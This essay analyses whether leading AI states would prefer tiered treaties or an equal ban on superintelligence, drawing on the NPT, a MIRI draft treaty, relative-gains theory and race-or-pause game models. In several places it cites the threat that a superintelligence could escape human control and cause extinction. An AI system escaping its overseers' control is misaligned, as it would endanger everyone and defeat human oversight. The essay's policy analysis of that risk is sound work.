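# Why leading AI states may prefer tiered restrictions to an equal ban on superintelligence

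## Two ways to restrict superintelligence, and who would sign

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance at almost every cognitive task. No such system exists. Many AI companies say they intend to build one, and many researchers think that one built with present methods could escape human control and cause human extinction. In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and ordinary citizens signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. One state cannot achieve this alone, because its rivals would continue development, so proposals for a ban soon become proposals for a treaty.

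A treaty restricting superintelligence could take two forms. An equal ban forbids every party, including the strongest, from developing it. A tiered restriction lets a few recognized states keep capabilities or activities that all other parties give up. The states now ahead in AI, above all the United States and China, have a reason to prefer a tiered restriction because it lets them stay ahead.

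### The nuclear precedent

The best-known tiered restriction is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. In Article I, these five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them. In Article II, all other parties promise not to make or acquire any. Article IV recognizes every party's right to peaceful nuclear technology. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament, but sets no deadline for disarmament. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

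Designers of AI agreements on both sides of the equal-or-tiered question have borrowed from this text.

### An equal ban: the MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft of an equal ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with fifteen articles and commentary. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with today's techniques to end in catastrophe. Under Article I, each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence" and must prevent anyone within its borders from doing so. The article makes no exception for any state. It also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI", since nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

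For legal purposes, the draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely wait to observe that ability, so the rules limit the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission, while runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring. The draft forbids runs above 10^24 and further training of an existing model beyond 10^23. It treats any unauthorized development over the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

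These limits are low. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train according to Epoch AI, a research institute, which is about twenty times the permitted amount. But a low limit on computation does not guarantee weak models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with about a fifth of GPT-4's computation, yet R1 scored 139 to GPT-4's 126 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Because better methods made up for the smaller amount of computation, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues themselves call this restriction controversial and "normally a bad idea".

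Most present uses of AI would continue. Companies could keep running their existing models, and the draft allows self-driving cars, medical diagnosis, industrial automation and other narrow applications. Owners of more than 16 H100-class chips (Nvidia's H100 is a standard AI chip, and 16 of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

The ban applies equally to every party, but two states have special powers over how it is run. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, an Executive Council consisting at first of the United States and China decides by unanimity and can veto decisions by the technical body that runs inspections. A training run in the monitored range needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller parties would have much less say. The parties would deny advanced chips to states that stay outside the agreement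 and, as a last resort, could attack a facility that was building superintelligence.

The preamble and Article I follow the NPT's model but leave out its two classes of state. Two of the draft's comparisons with the NPT explain why. First, the NPT was meant to contain a weapon that already existed, so its drafters had to deal with the governments that owned it. Nobody owns a superintelligence, so there is no possessor to recognize. Second, the world has so far lived with India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquiring nuclear weapons despite the NPT, but Scher and colleagues hold that a single superintelligence built outside the agreement would be about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that is right, a licence for the United States is as dangerous as a licence for any other state, and an upper tier makes no sense.

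That step depends on what one thinks the main danger is. Someone who mainly fears that the wrong government will control superintelligence could accept every other premise of the draft and still want an upper tier that includes their own government. The draft lists among its drawbacks that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

### A tiered design: Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from the same nuclear treaty but proposes a very different arrangement. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, the states that make the specialized chips needed to train the largest models would export them in quantity only to countries that comply with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. This agency would be a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. To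 comply, a country would have to regulate its own frontier developers to the agency's standard and keep track of its chips. A country that didn't comply would be denied these exports, but could apply again once it met the requirements. Belfield thinks the threat would be effective because chips become outdated so fast that a country without access to new generations could no longer compete at the frontier, however many older chips it had stockpiled.

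The agreement aims only to keep frontier training out of places without safeguards, not to stop it. In the same paper, Belfield separately proposes that a partnership of the US government, its allies and Western AI companies do the training, pooling money for the largest runs on the way to human-level AI. He names Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia as possible partners. He calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable", and he expects that the new agency, too, would probably start without China.

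Together, the two proposals would create three layers of countries. A US-led group would train the most capable systems, compliant countries could buy chips, and the rest of the world, probably including China, would go without them. Belfield concedes that critics may say the plan repeats the NPT's "unfair divide", and that big chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it. On China, he answers that American export controls had already cut it off from the best chips, so an agreement with a compliance test would at least offer it a way to regain access.

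### Where tiers come from

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement creates tiers by applying one rule to unequal states, without naming a privileged state in any clause. The NPT, by contrast, writes its tiers into the text, with a cutoff date that no latecomer can meet. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a condition on imports burdens importers much more than the country whose companies design the chips. A worldwide freeze on the size of data centres would work in the same way, since every government would accept the same rule but the country with the largest data centres would keep them.

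A rule worded equally for all states can also restrict the strongest ones most. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would not constrain a country where nobody trains models of that size, but it would greatly constrain the United States. The wording is therefore a poor guide to whether a design is equal or tiered. It is safer to ask what each state could still do the day after signing that its neighbours could not, and whether a state in the lower tier could ever move up. Belfield's rule would allow this, at least on paper, but the NPT does not.

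Tiers would be harder to write openly into an AI treaty than into the NPT, whose drafters could separate countries by whether they had tested a bomb. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that AI's strategic value rises continuously with performance, though it allows that superintelligence might change this by giving its first owner a lasting advantage. Without such an advantage, any cut-off between the tiers would be arbitrary, and governments just below it would have every reason to dispute it or hurry to pass it before the treaty took effect.

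### The frontier states and the size of the US lead

A frontier state is one with developers on its territory who can train the most capable AI systems, or nearly so. The United States and China clearly qualify; Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* places them "far ahead of everyone else". Britain has a partial claim through Google DeepMind, which Epoch lists under both Britain and the United States. France has Mistral, but its Medium 3 model scored 135 on Epoch's index in May 2025, when OpenAI's o3 already stood at 147. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

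The short gap is most usefully measured in time. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The comparison covers models up to about December 2025. Estimates from 2026 are similar. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in the autumn Epoch put the gap between GLM 5.3, a leading Chinese model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months. The article suggests that tighter chip rules could widen the gap to nine months.

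Other measures suggest the lead is close to nothing. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 called the performance gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March, as Business Today (2026) reported. On 5 October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% on the LiveBench tests, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. On a different index, which Tom's Hardware quotes, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. These figures depend heavily on which questions the testers ask. For a treaty, it seems more useful to measure the lead in months, because that bears directly on how long a leader that stopped could expect to stay in front.

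Chinese laboratories advance partly by learning from the outputs of American models and copying methods that American companies have already proven. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow in this way. If the United States stopped, China would have less to copy, so the American lead may last longer than the usual figure.

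The gap in computing power is far greater. Epoch AI estimated on 27 October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, even counting Chinese-made chips. It also expects Huawei, China's main hope for domestic chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She suspects that in practice they would always want a larger lead.

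### Two claims that sound like one

"The leading states would want a tiered deal" can mean that they would prefer a tiered deal to an equal ban, or that they would reject an equal ban even if it were the only deal on offer. If T, B and N are the values a government places on a tiered deal, an equal ban and no agreement, the first claim is that T is greater than B, and the second is that N is greater than B.

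Whether a government prefers tiered restrictions to an equal ban is a separate question from whether it would sign an equal ban. Suppose two governments both like tiered restrictions best. One expects an unrestrained race to end in disaster, so it prefers an equal ban to no agreement. The other expects to win the race, so it prefers no agreement to an equal ban. If an equal ban is the only offer, the first signs and the second refuses. They differ in what they expect to happen if talks fail, and an argument about the benefits of staying ahead does not settle that.

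The refusal claim probably matters more in practice. States in the lower tier have to sign a tiered treaty too, or the leaders have to pressure them into it, for example by restricting their chip supply. If enough of those states refuse, T is no longer an option and only B and N remain. The refusal claim is also harder to test. A government that would eventually accept an equal ban has good reason to deny this while it hopes for something better, so public refusals are weak evidence.

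China complicates even the ranking claim. It trails the United States but leads nearly everyone else, so the value of T to Beijing depends on which tier it would occupy. A deal that let both powers continue while others stopped might suit it very well. Belfield's arrangement would probably leave China out, and Beijing could easily prefer an equal ban that also bound the United States.

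## What each design does to a leading state's advantage

Suppose the leading state scores 100 on an invented scale of AI capability, its closest follower 80 and a typical third state 50. In this example, each gains 40 points a year without an agreement. The follower is then six months behind the leader, the time it needs to gain 20 points, and the third state is 15 months behind. Real progress is far less even, but most estimates put American and Chinese models roughly six months apart.

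Under a common ceiling at 110, every state may develop its AI up to that level. The leader reaches it after three months and must stop there. The follower reaches it after nine months and the third state after 18, and from then on no state is ahead. A higher ceiling only delays this. With the ceiling at 200, the follower would need three years to catch up.

A freeze at present levels has the opposite effect. Development stops, the 20-point gap stays, and a follower that was six months behind can't reach the leader's position while the freeze lasts. If the parties only agree to slow down, say to 20 points a year each, the gap also stays at 20 points, but the follower now needs a year to cover it instead of six months.

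Tiered rules mostly affect whoever is in the lower tier. If the leader and the follower carry on while everyone else stops, the two keep their distance from each other and the third state drops far behind both. If only the leader may carry on, the follower drops behind too. After 18 months the three would stand as follows:

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Third state | Leader's margin over the follower |
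|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 160 | 140 | 110 | 20 points, 6 months |
| Common ceiling at 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | None |
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 80 | 50 | 20 points |
| Half speed for everyone | 130 | 110 | 80 | 20 points, 12 months |
| Two-state upper tier | 160 | 140 | 50 | 20 points, 6 months |
| One-state upper tier | 160 | 80 | 50 | 80 points |

The ceiling, the freeze and the slowdown each apply the same rule to every state, but their effects are unequal. The leader loses its whole advantage under the ceiling and gains six months under the slowdown.

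The MIRI draft would work more like a freeze than a ceiling, at least at first, because it lets companies keep their existing models. The countries with the best models on the day of signing would still have them, and the United States would mainly give up its chance to get further ahead. It would also keep its chips, though under supervision. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times China's AI computing power, so even if both countries ended up with equally good models, it could run many more copies.

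A freeze isn't neutral for the follower either. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) cites the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a line China had largely imposed after 1962. India gave up nothing it held but accepted less than it wanted, and in that sense it lost. China would be in India's position under a freeze on AI.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

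How much a leading state minds losing ground depends on whether it judges a deal by its absolute gain (what it gets) or its relative gain (what it gets compared with its rival). Realist theorists of international relations think that states watch relative gains closely. According to *Reckless States and Realism* (2019), Kenneth Waltz, one of the main realists, starts by assuming that states are the key actors in a world with no authority above them and that they want above all to survive. He deduces that each state will try to be somewhat more powerful than its potential rivals, because this improves its odds of survival, though it doesn't guarantee it.

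Joseph Grieco applied this reasoning to cooperation in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). His opponents were liberal institutionalists, who accepted that states have no authority above them but thought that international institutions could still help them work together. Grieco replied that a state will turn down a deal that would bring it large gains if it expects its partner to gain even more. He expressed the value of a deal to a state like this:

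U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. If k is 0, the state cares only about its own gain. If k is 1, each point by which the rival's gain exceeds the state's cancels one point of the state's own gain. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies.

Under Grieco's formula, a state would accept some deals that it would refuse under his verbal rule. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, imagines a state that would gain 25 from a deal while its partner gained 60. By the verbal rule, the state should refuse because its partner comes out 35 ahead. But if k, the weight the formula gives to that gap, is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, which is positive, so it signs. Lieshout also objects that Grieco neglects what happens without a deal. A state that faces certain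 destruction by an enemy will ally with another state even if that state gains far more from the alliance. Gains therefore have to be measured against what the state expects without a deal.

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traces k to the constraints that states face rather than to national temperament. In its model, if a state could use an advantage to attack its rival with acceptable losses, the rival has to worry about every gap, and cooperation breaks down. If both sides would lose too much in a war, a gap is much less threatening and they can both take the absolute gains. The same government could therefore have a high k on one subject and a low k on another.

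Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation most when there are only two states. When there are many, a state that rejects a good deal because its partner would gain more also falls behind the others, which keep making deals with each other. Frontier AI is close to the two-state case because no third state is near enough to the United States and China to make either regret refusing a deal.

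### An example with numbers

Suppose an equal ban would benefit the leader by 10 and the follower by 16, a tiered deal with both in the upper tier would benefit each by 6, and no deal would benefit neither. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Both states gain more from the ban than from the tiered deal because the ban removes more of the danger they share. The follower gains more than the leader because the ban also stops the leader from staying ahead.

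The ban is worth 10 − 6k to the leader, and the tiered deal is worth 6 because it opens no new gap. If k is below 2/3, the leader ranks the ban first. If k is between 2/3 and 5/3, it ranks the tiered deal first but would still accept the ban over no deal. Above 5/3, the ban's value to the leader is negative, so it refuses. The ban is worth 16 + 6k to the follower, so the follower ranks it first at every k.

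Leading states would therefore prefer tiers with only a moderate k, but they would reject an equal ban only if k were two and a half times as high. A leading state with k at 1 would argue for tiers throughout the negotiations, perhaps fiercely, but would sign the ban if nothing else was on offer.

These thresholds depend on how much the follower gains from the ban, which the treaty's designers can influence. If they chose a freeze instead of a low ceiling, the follower might gain only 11 to the leader's 10. The leader would then rank the tiered deal first only if its k was above 4, and would refuse the ban only if its k was above 10. The follower could also compensate the leader under the original ban. A concession worth 3, for instance on trade, would leave each of them with 13, and the leader would then rank the ban first however sensitive it was to gaps. So a relative-gains objection to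 an equal ban depends partly on the ban's terms. It is harder to say whether a government would trust the other side to keep making the concession.

A one-state upper tier has the opposite problem. If it brings the leader 8 and the follower 2, the follower values the deal at 2 − 6k and refuses it once k is above 1/3. Even a government only slightly worried about its rival would reject an offer that left it better off in absolute terms.

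### China's two gaps

China trails the United States but leads other states, so it has two gaps to consider. Suppose a third state would gain 20 from an equal ban, because a common limit would let it catch up with both powers, and 2 from a tiered deal that puts it in the lower tier. Under the ban, China gains 6 more than the United States but 4 less than the third state. Under the tiered deal, it gains as much as the United States and 4 more than the third state.

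If China has a k of 1 towards both the United States and third states, the ban is worth 16 + 6 − 4 = 18 to it and the tiered deal 6 + 4 = 10. With these numbers, China would have to care more than twice as much about its lead over third states as about its distance from the United States to prefer the tiered deal. That seems unlikely, given that the United States is its main rival and controls much of its chip supply. The upper tier would be attractive to Beijing mostly in comparison with the lower tier.

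China's lead over third states also depends heavily on what one measures. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI development, China about 15%, and all other countries together 10%. Epoch AI's more recent figures give China 10% and all other countries together about 18%. The two counts may not be comparable. A country with a tenth of the world's computing power might reasonably want to stop others from catching up, but it would have an even stronger reason to want a limit on the United States.

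Leading states could create a shared upper tier without a universal treaty. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a proposal by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe for an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would set and enforce standards for distinguishing military AI systems from civilian ones, for example through special hardware or watermarks. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to government contracts. But the cartel is meant to manage competition among its members, so it would do little to stop any of them from developing superintelligence.

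### Sharing technology to keep followers out

If a follower won't accept a place in the lower tier without compensation, the leader could offer some. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, examines which kinds of compensation would work and finds that transferring technology can succeed where money fails.

Paying a laggard to stay out of the race creates a commitment problem. If the leader pays in yearly installments, it will eventually be so far ahead that the laggard can no longer compete, and the leader will then have no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything in advance, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. A laggard that receives technology instead stays close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a reason to continue.

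In Stafford and Trager's model, two states build up AI knowledge one discovery at a time. In each period they decide whether to do research, which costs money, may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms them both. Neither knows how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI, meaning a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation completely. The state that reaches it first receives a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss. At the end of each period, the state that is ahead may share some of its knowledge. Sharing reduces the leader's benefit, because it gets the full benefit of a discovery that it alone has but must split the benefit of one that both have.

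Under the cooperative arrangement, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the agreement, both return to racing permanently. When the leader reaches transformative AI, it keeps that discovery to itself. The laggard agrees to come second in return for a growing stock of tested technology without the expense of research, and both states suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

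The arrangement is stable only at certain gaps between the leader and the laggard. When ordinary AI advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, in some cases without getting anything in return (Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect). When ordinary advances are worth more, even a distant laggard wants to do its own research, and the leader will share only with a laggard that might overtake it. The gap then can't be too small or too large. In one case that Stafford and Trager calculate, both sides cooperate when the gap is two discoveries. When it is one, the laggard prefers to race, and when it is three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing. If ordinary advances are worth too much, the two sides race whatever the gap.

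Raising the stakes of transformative AI can make this bargain easier, because a leader with more to lose from coming second is willing to share with a laggard that is further behind.

For a leading state this is almost the ideal tiered restriction, since it wins the race and the other side helps by not competing. But the model doesn't show that such a deal is better than an equal ban, because Stafford and Trager compare it only with a race. In their cooperative arrangement, the leader continues until it reaches transformative AI. They also assume that getting there first benefits the winner. If the winner might lose control of what it has built, the laggard has much less reason to stop competing.

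Trading technology for restraint would also be difficult in practice with China. The leader can only secure restraint by offering technology that the laggard couldn't get otherwise, and Chinese laboratories already learn a great deal from American models while doing their own research. The United States would first have to stop the leaks and then offer some of the same knowledge in exchange for restraint. It is trying to stop the leaks, but there is little sign of it offering the knowledge.

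### Whether a lead in AI is decisive

If Powell is right, k depends on what a state could do to its rival with a lead in AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the advantage could be large and lasting. The company, which would benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models. A developer with more computing power can run more experiments, find better training methods and use its models to help build their successors. Its advantage in computing power therefore becomes an advantage in methods, and then a durable lead in AI.

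In Anthropic's favourable scenario, American companies release models in 2028 that China can't match until 2029 or 2030. The United States uses that time to secure its networks, attract allies and set international rules. Anthropic expects that a government could field a new targeting or drone coordination ability within weeks. The company supports safety talks with China but thinks they go best when the American lead is large. This gives Washington a reason to negotiate later and Beijing a reason to want a limit now, before the gap grows.

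In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue mainly that AI know-how leaks to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But the release itself showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson add that a military lead would be permanent only if the leader used it to conquer or disable its rival, and they think people who talk of winning the race should say whether they mean this.

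Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line and describes an ongoing contest for advantage, so the disagreement is about how long an advantage lasts. The two sides may partly be talking about different advantages, because a lead in models can disappear within months while the lead in chips behind it lasts for many years. Arbel and Tokson admit that leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, capital and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. Much of the American advantage in computing power comes from the same sources.

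Even a large lead in chips may put a country only a few months ahead, though. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States has five times China's computing power, but expects China to trail by only three to six months through 2028 because American chips are spread across many companies. If China combined most of its chips in one national project, that project would have about 10% of the world's computing power, compared with 15–20% for the largest American project.

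A few months could still be decisive if AI began to speed up its own development. AI Futures Project models a stage at which AI systems make AI progress 25 times as fast. A leader that reached this stage six months early could make twelve and a half years' worth of normal progress in those six months. The forecast depends heavily on timing, since the same group expects China to be in a strong position if the acceleration comes only in the 2030s. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would produce the exponential gains needed for a durable lead, because returns usually diminish and because hardware and electricity would become bottlenecks.

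Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, also expect diminishing returns. They conclude that export controls only postpone the day when China has very powerful AI, even if it never quite equals American AI. They point out that the two countries' interests coincide on human extinction, since both would lose, but conflict over less extreme outcomes, where AI works well enough and relative power matters. A government that thinks mostly about those outcomes will have a high k, while one that thinks mostly about extinction will hardly care about the gap.

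Nuclear weapons may limit the value of any of these leads. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks, wouldn't let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions. AI wouldn't provide a perfect defence against retaliation either. A country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed opponent. If Fearon is right, Powell's reasoning implies a fairly low k between Washington and Beijing.

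But governments act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that a state may attack because it fears its rival is about to gain a disarming capability, even if that capability is a fantasy. Leaders who believe the first country to build superintelligence will control the world have a high k whether or not they are right.

They may also be right about superintelligence but not about less capable AI. Arbel and Tokson themselves call superintelligence's potential strategic advantages enormous, and Fearon's argument is about a less capable kind of AI. A single value of k is therefore misleading. Under an equal ban that held, the gap would be in ordinary AI, where an advantage is useful but probably not enough to defeat a nuclear power, so the leader could accept the follower catching up. Under a tiered deal that let both continue towards superintelligence, a gap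 of a few months could matter enormously, and the United States couldn't be sure of staying ahead. A leader that thinks superintelligence is decisive has a reason to prefer the ban, if it trusts the ban to hold.

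## How the risk of catastrophe changes the calculation

A lead in superintelligence is worth having only if the leader keeps control of what it builds. If the system might escape and kill everyone, a ban could leave the leading state better off even though it gave up its lead. This is the main objection to the idea that leading states will hold out for tiered restrictions. The objection relies only on self-interest, since the builder would die along with everyone else. Its strength depends partly on the size of the risk and partly on what happens to the lead while everyone holds back.

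### Racing and pausing in a two-state model

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, turn the objection into a game between a leader and a follower, each of which either races or pauses. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition. In the game, a state can win safely, which is worth 1, or lose safely, which is worth 1 − W. If the winner loses control of its system, both states pay a cost C. The model has five variables:

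- Δ is the capability gap, which combines computing power, research progress and economic size. At zero, the two states are level.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 0 the loser does as well as the winner, and at 1 it gets nothing.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be greater than 1, because extinction may be far worse than winning is good.
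- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is close to zero, even a tiny lead decides the race.
- s is the safety level, the chance that the winner's system stays under control. A state that pauses has an s of 1, and a state that races has an s of 0.85.

The 15% risk from racing is a judgement based on surveys. In the surveys Roussel and colleagues cite, 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome this bad, while median estimates for extinction were often near 5%.

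If both states choose the same policy, the leader's chance of winning is P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^((1−s)/σ), because precautions slow the rival down.

Setting W = 1, σ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.1 describes two hostile states with a modest gap between them. If both pause, the leader wins 73% of the time. It could raise this to 92% by racing alone, but it would also accept the 15% risk of catastrophe. The follower gains much more from racing alone, which could raise its chances from 27% to 62%.

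The leader compares 0.731, its payoff if both pause, with 0.924 × (0.85 − 0.15C), its payoff from racing alone. It prefers to pause once C reaches about 0.39. The follower compares 0.269 with 0.622 × (0.85 − 0.15C) and prefers to pause only once C reaches about 2.79. Roussel and colleagues call these the cooperation thresholds, and their general formula is

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1−s)/σ)) × L − 1

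where L is the rival's chance of winning when both choose the same policy. The likelier a state is to lose a fair contest, the more it has to fear catastrophe before it will pause.

A second pair of thresholds marks where a state would pause even if its rival raced. With the same numbers, these are about 4.31 for the leader and 13.4 for the follower. Together, the thresholds produce four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, where C is below 2.79, a mutual race is the only stable outcome, meaning the only one that neither state could improve on by changing its own policy. In Trust, where C is between 2.79 and 4.31, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the result depends on what each state expects the other to do. In Safe Harmony, where C is above 4.31, the leader pauses whatever happens, and the follower then prefers to pause too. The fourth world, Subversion, needs a larger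 gap. At Δ = 0.2, the leader pauses regardless and the follower races to overtake it when C is between about 1.35 and 3.56.

Lower stakes and greater uncertainty both make pausing easier. If W falls to 0.7, the follower's cooperation threshold drops from 2.79 to 1.65, and the leader pauses at any C. If σ rises to 0.2 instead, the follower's threshold drops to 1.19, because a burst of speed has less effect on who wins.

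### Why the follower holds out

Under the "moratorium" in this model, each state slows down to make its system safe, and then one of them still wins. This differs from an equal ban in the usual sense, under which the leader has the most to lose, and helps explain why the leader is the easier state to persuade. Roussel and colleagues intend σ to cover doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so the model has no outcome in which nobody builds it.

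This deal is very good for the leader, which keeps its 73% chance of supremacy and avoids the risk of catastrophe. The follower must accept probable defeat, which is worth nothing to it when W is 1. A longer lead widens the difference. At Δ = 0.2, the leader would pause even if losing control did it no harm, while the follower would pause only if C were at least 3.56.

The model therefore represents an agreed slowdown more closely than a prohibition. It supports the already widely accepted idea that leading states will accept restraint that preserves their lead.

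### A ban that nobody wins

Suppose instead that neither state builds superintelligence while the ban lasts, and that this is worth q = 0.5 to each of them, halfway between winning and losing safely. Roussel and colleagues don't examine this case, so the calculation below applies their formulas to it, with the same numbers as before.

A state that refuses the ban can expect its rival to carry on developing superintelligence, so the alternative to the ban is a mutual race. The ban is worth 0.5 to each state. The race is worth only 0.23 − 0.15C to the follower, so the follower accepts the ban at any C. The leader is now the only state that might refuse. The race is worth 0.85 × 0.731 − 0.15C to the leader, or about 0.62 − 0.15C, so it prefers the ban once C reaches about 0.81.

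Preferring an agreement to a race isn't the same as wanting to keep it, and the two comparisons give different thresholds:

| Agreement | Compared with | Leader accepts if | Follower accepts if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause that one state eventually wins | Mutual race | Always | Always |
| Pause that one state eventually wins | Racing alone | C is at least 0.39 | C is at least 2.79 |
| Ban that nobody wins | Mutual race | C is at least 0.81 | Always |
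| Ban that nobody wins | Racing alone | C is at least 2.33 | C is at least 2.33 |

The last row assumes that a state that races while the other observes a true ban is certain to reach superintelligence first. Both states then face the same temptation to cheat, which inspection would have to counter wherever C is below 2.33. Under the pause, both states always do better than in a mutual race because they have the same contest without the accidents, so the only obstacle is the temptation to cheat.

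A longer lead (Δ = 0.2) also makes the leader more willing to accept the pause, which preserves that lead, but less willing to accept the true ban, which does not. The leader now prefers the true ban to a race only if C is at least 1.66.

The leader's threshold also depends heavily on q. If the leader values the ban at only 0.3, C has to reach 2.14. If the ban works like a freeze and leaves the leader with the best existing models and most of the chips, the leader might value it at 0.6, and a C of 0.14 is enough. These values already reflect k, the sensitivity to relative gains, because a leader that hates to see its rival catch up will assign a lower q to any ban that allows it.

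A C of 0.81 means that catastrophe is worse than a safe defeat by about four-fifths of the distance between defeat and victory. That seems like a low threshold, since anyone who thinks extinction is vastly worse than coming second will be far above it. But a leader who thinks living under a rival's superintelligence would be almost as bad as extinction has a C near zero, and would rather race than accept a ban worth 0.5.

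*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simpler model that also includes an outcome in which nobody builds, valued at 0. It finds that a mutual ban is stable once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W here is the gain from winning and D is the loss from doom. This threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to a footnote, when one side is favoured to win and the risk is low enough, that side may prefer a mutual race to a mutual ban even though the other doesn't, which is the same asymmetry as in the recalculation above.

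### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. An agreement can then survive as long as each side is confident enough that the other will hold back.

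Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, show how the same race can be either. Two identical countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of being first, which is below one half. As soon as either accelerates, both pay a cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

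(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game, their term for the trust dilemma, if the inequality runs the other way. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, accelerating alone adds 0.2 to a country's chance of gaining an extra 8, which is worth 1.6. If c is below 1.6, both countries accelerate. If it is above 1.6, they can both stay at the baseline, though a mutual race remains stable too.

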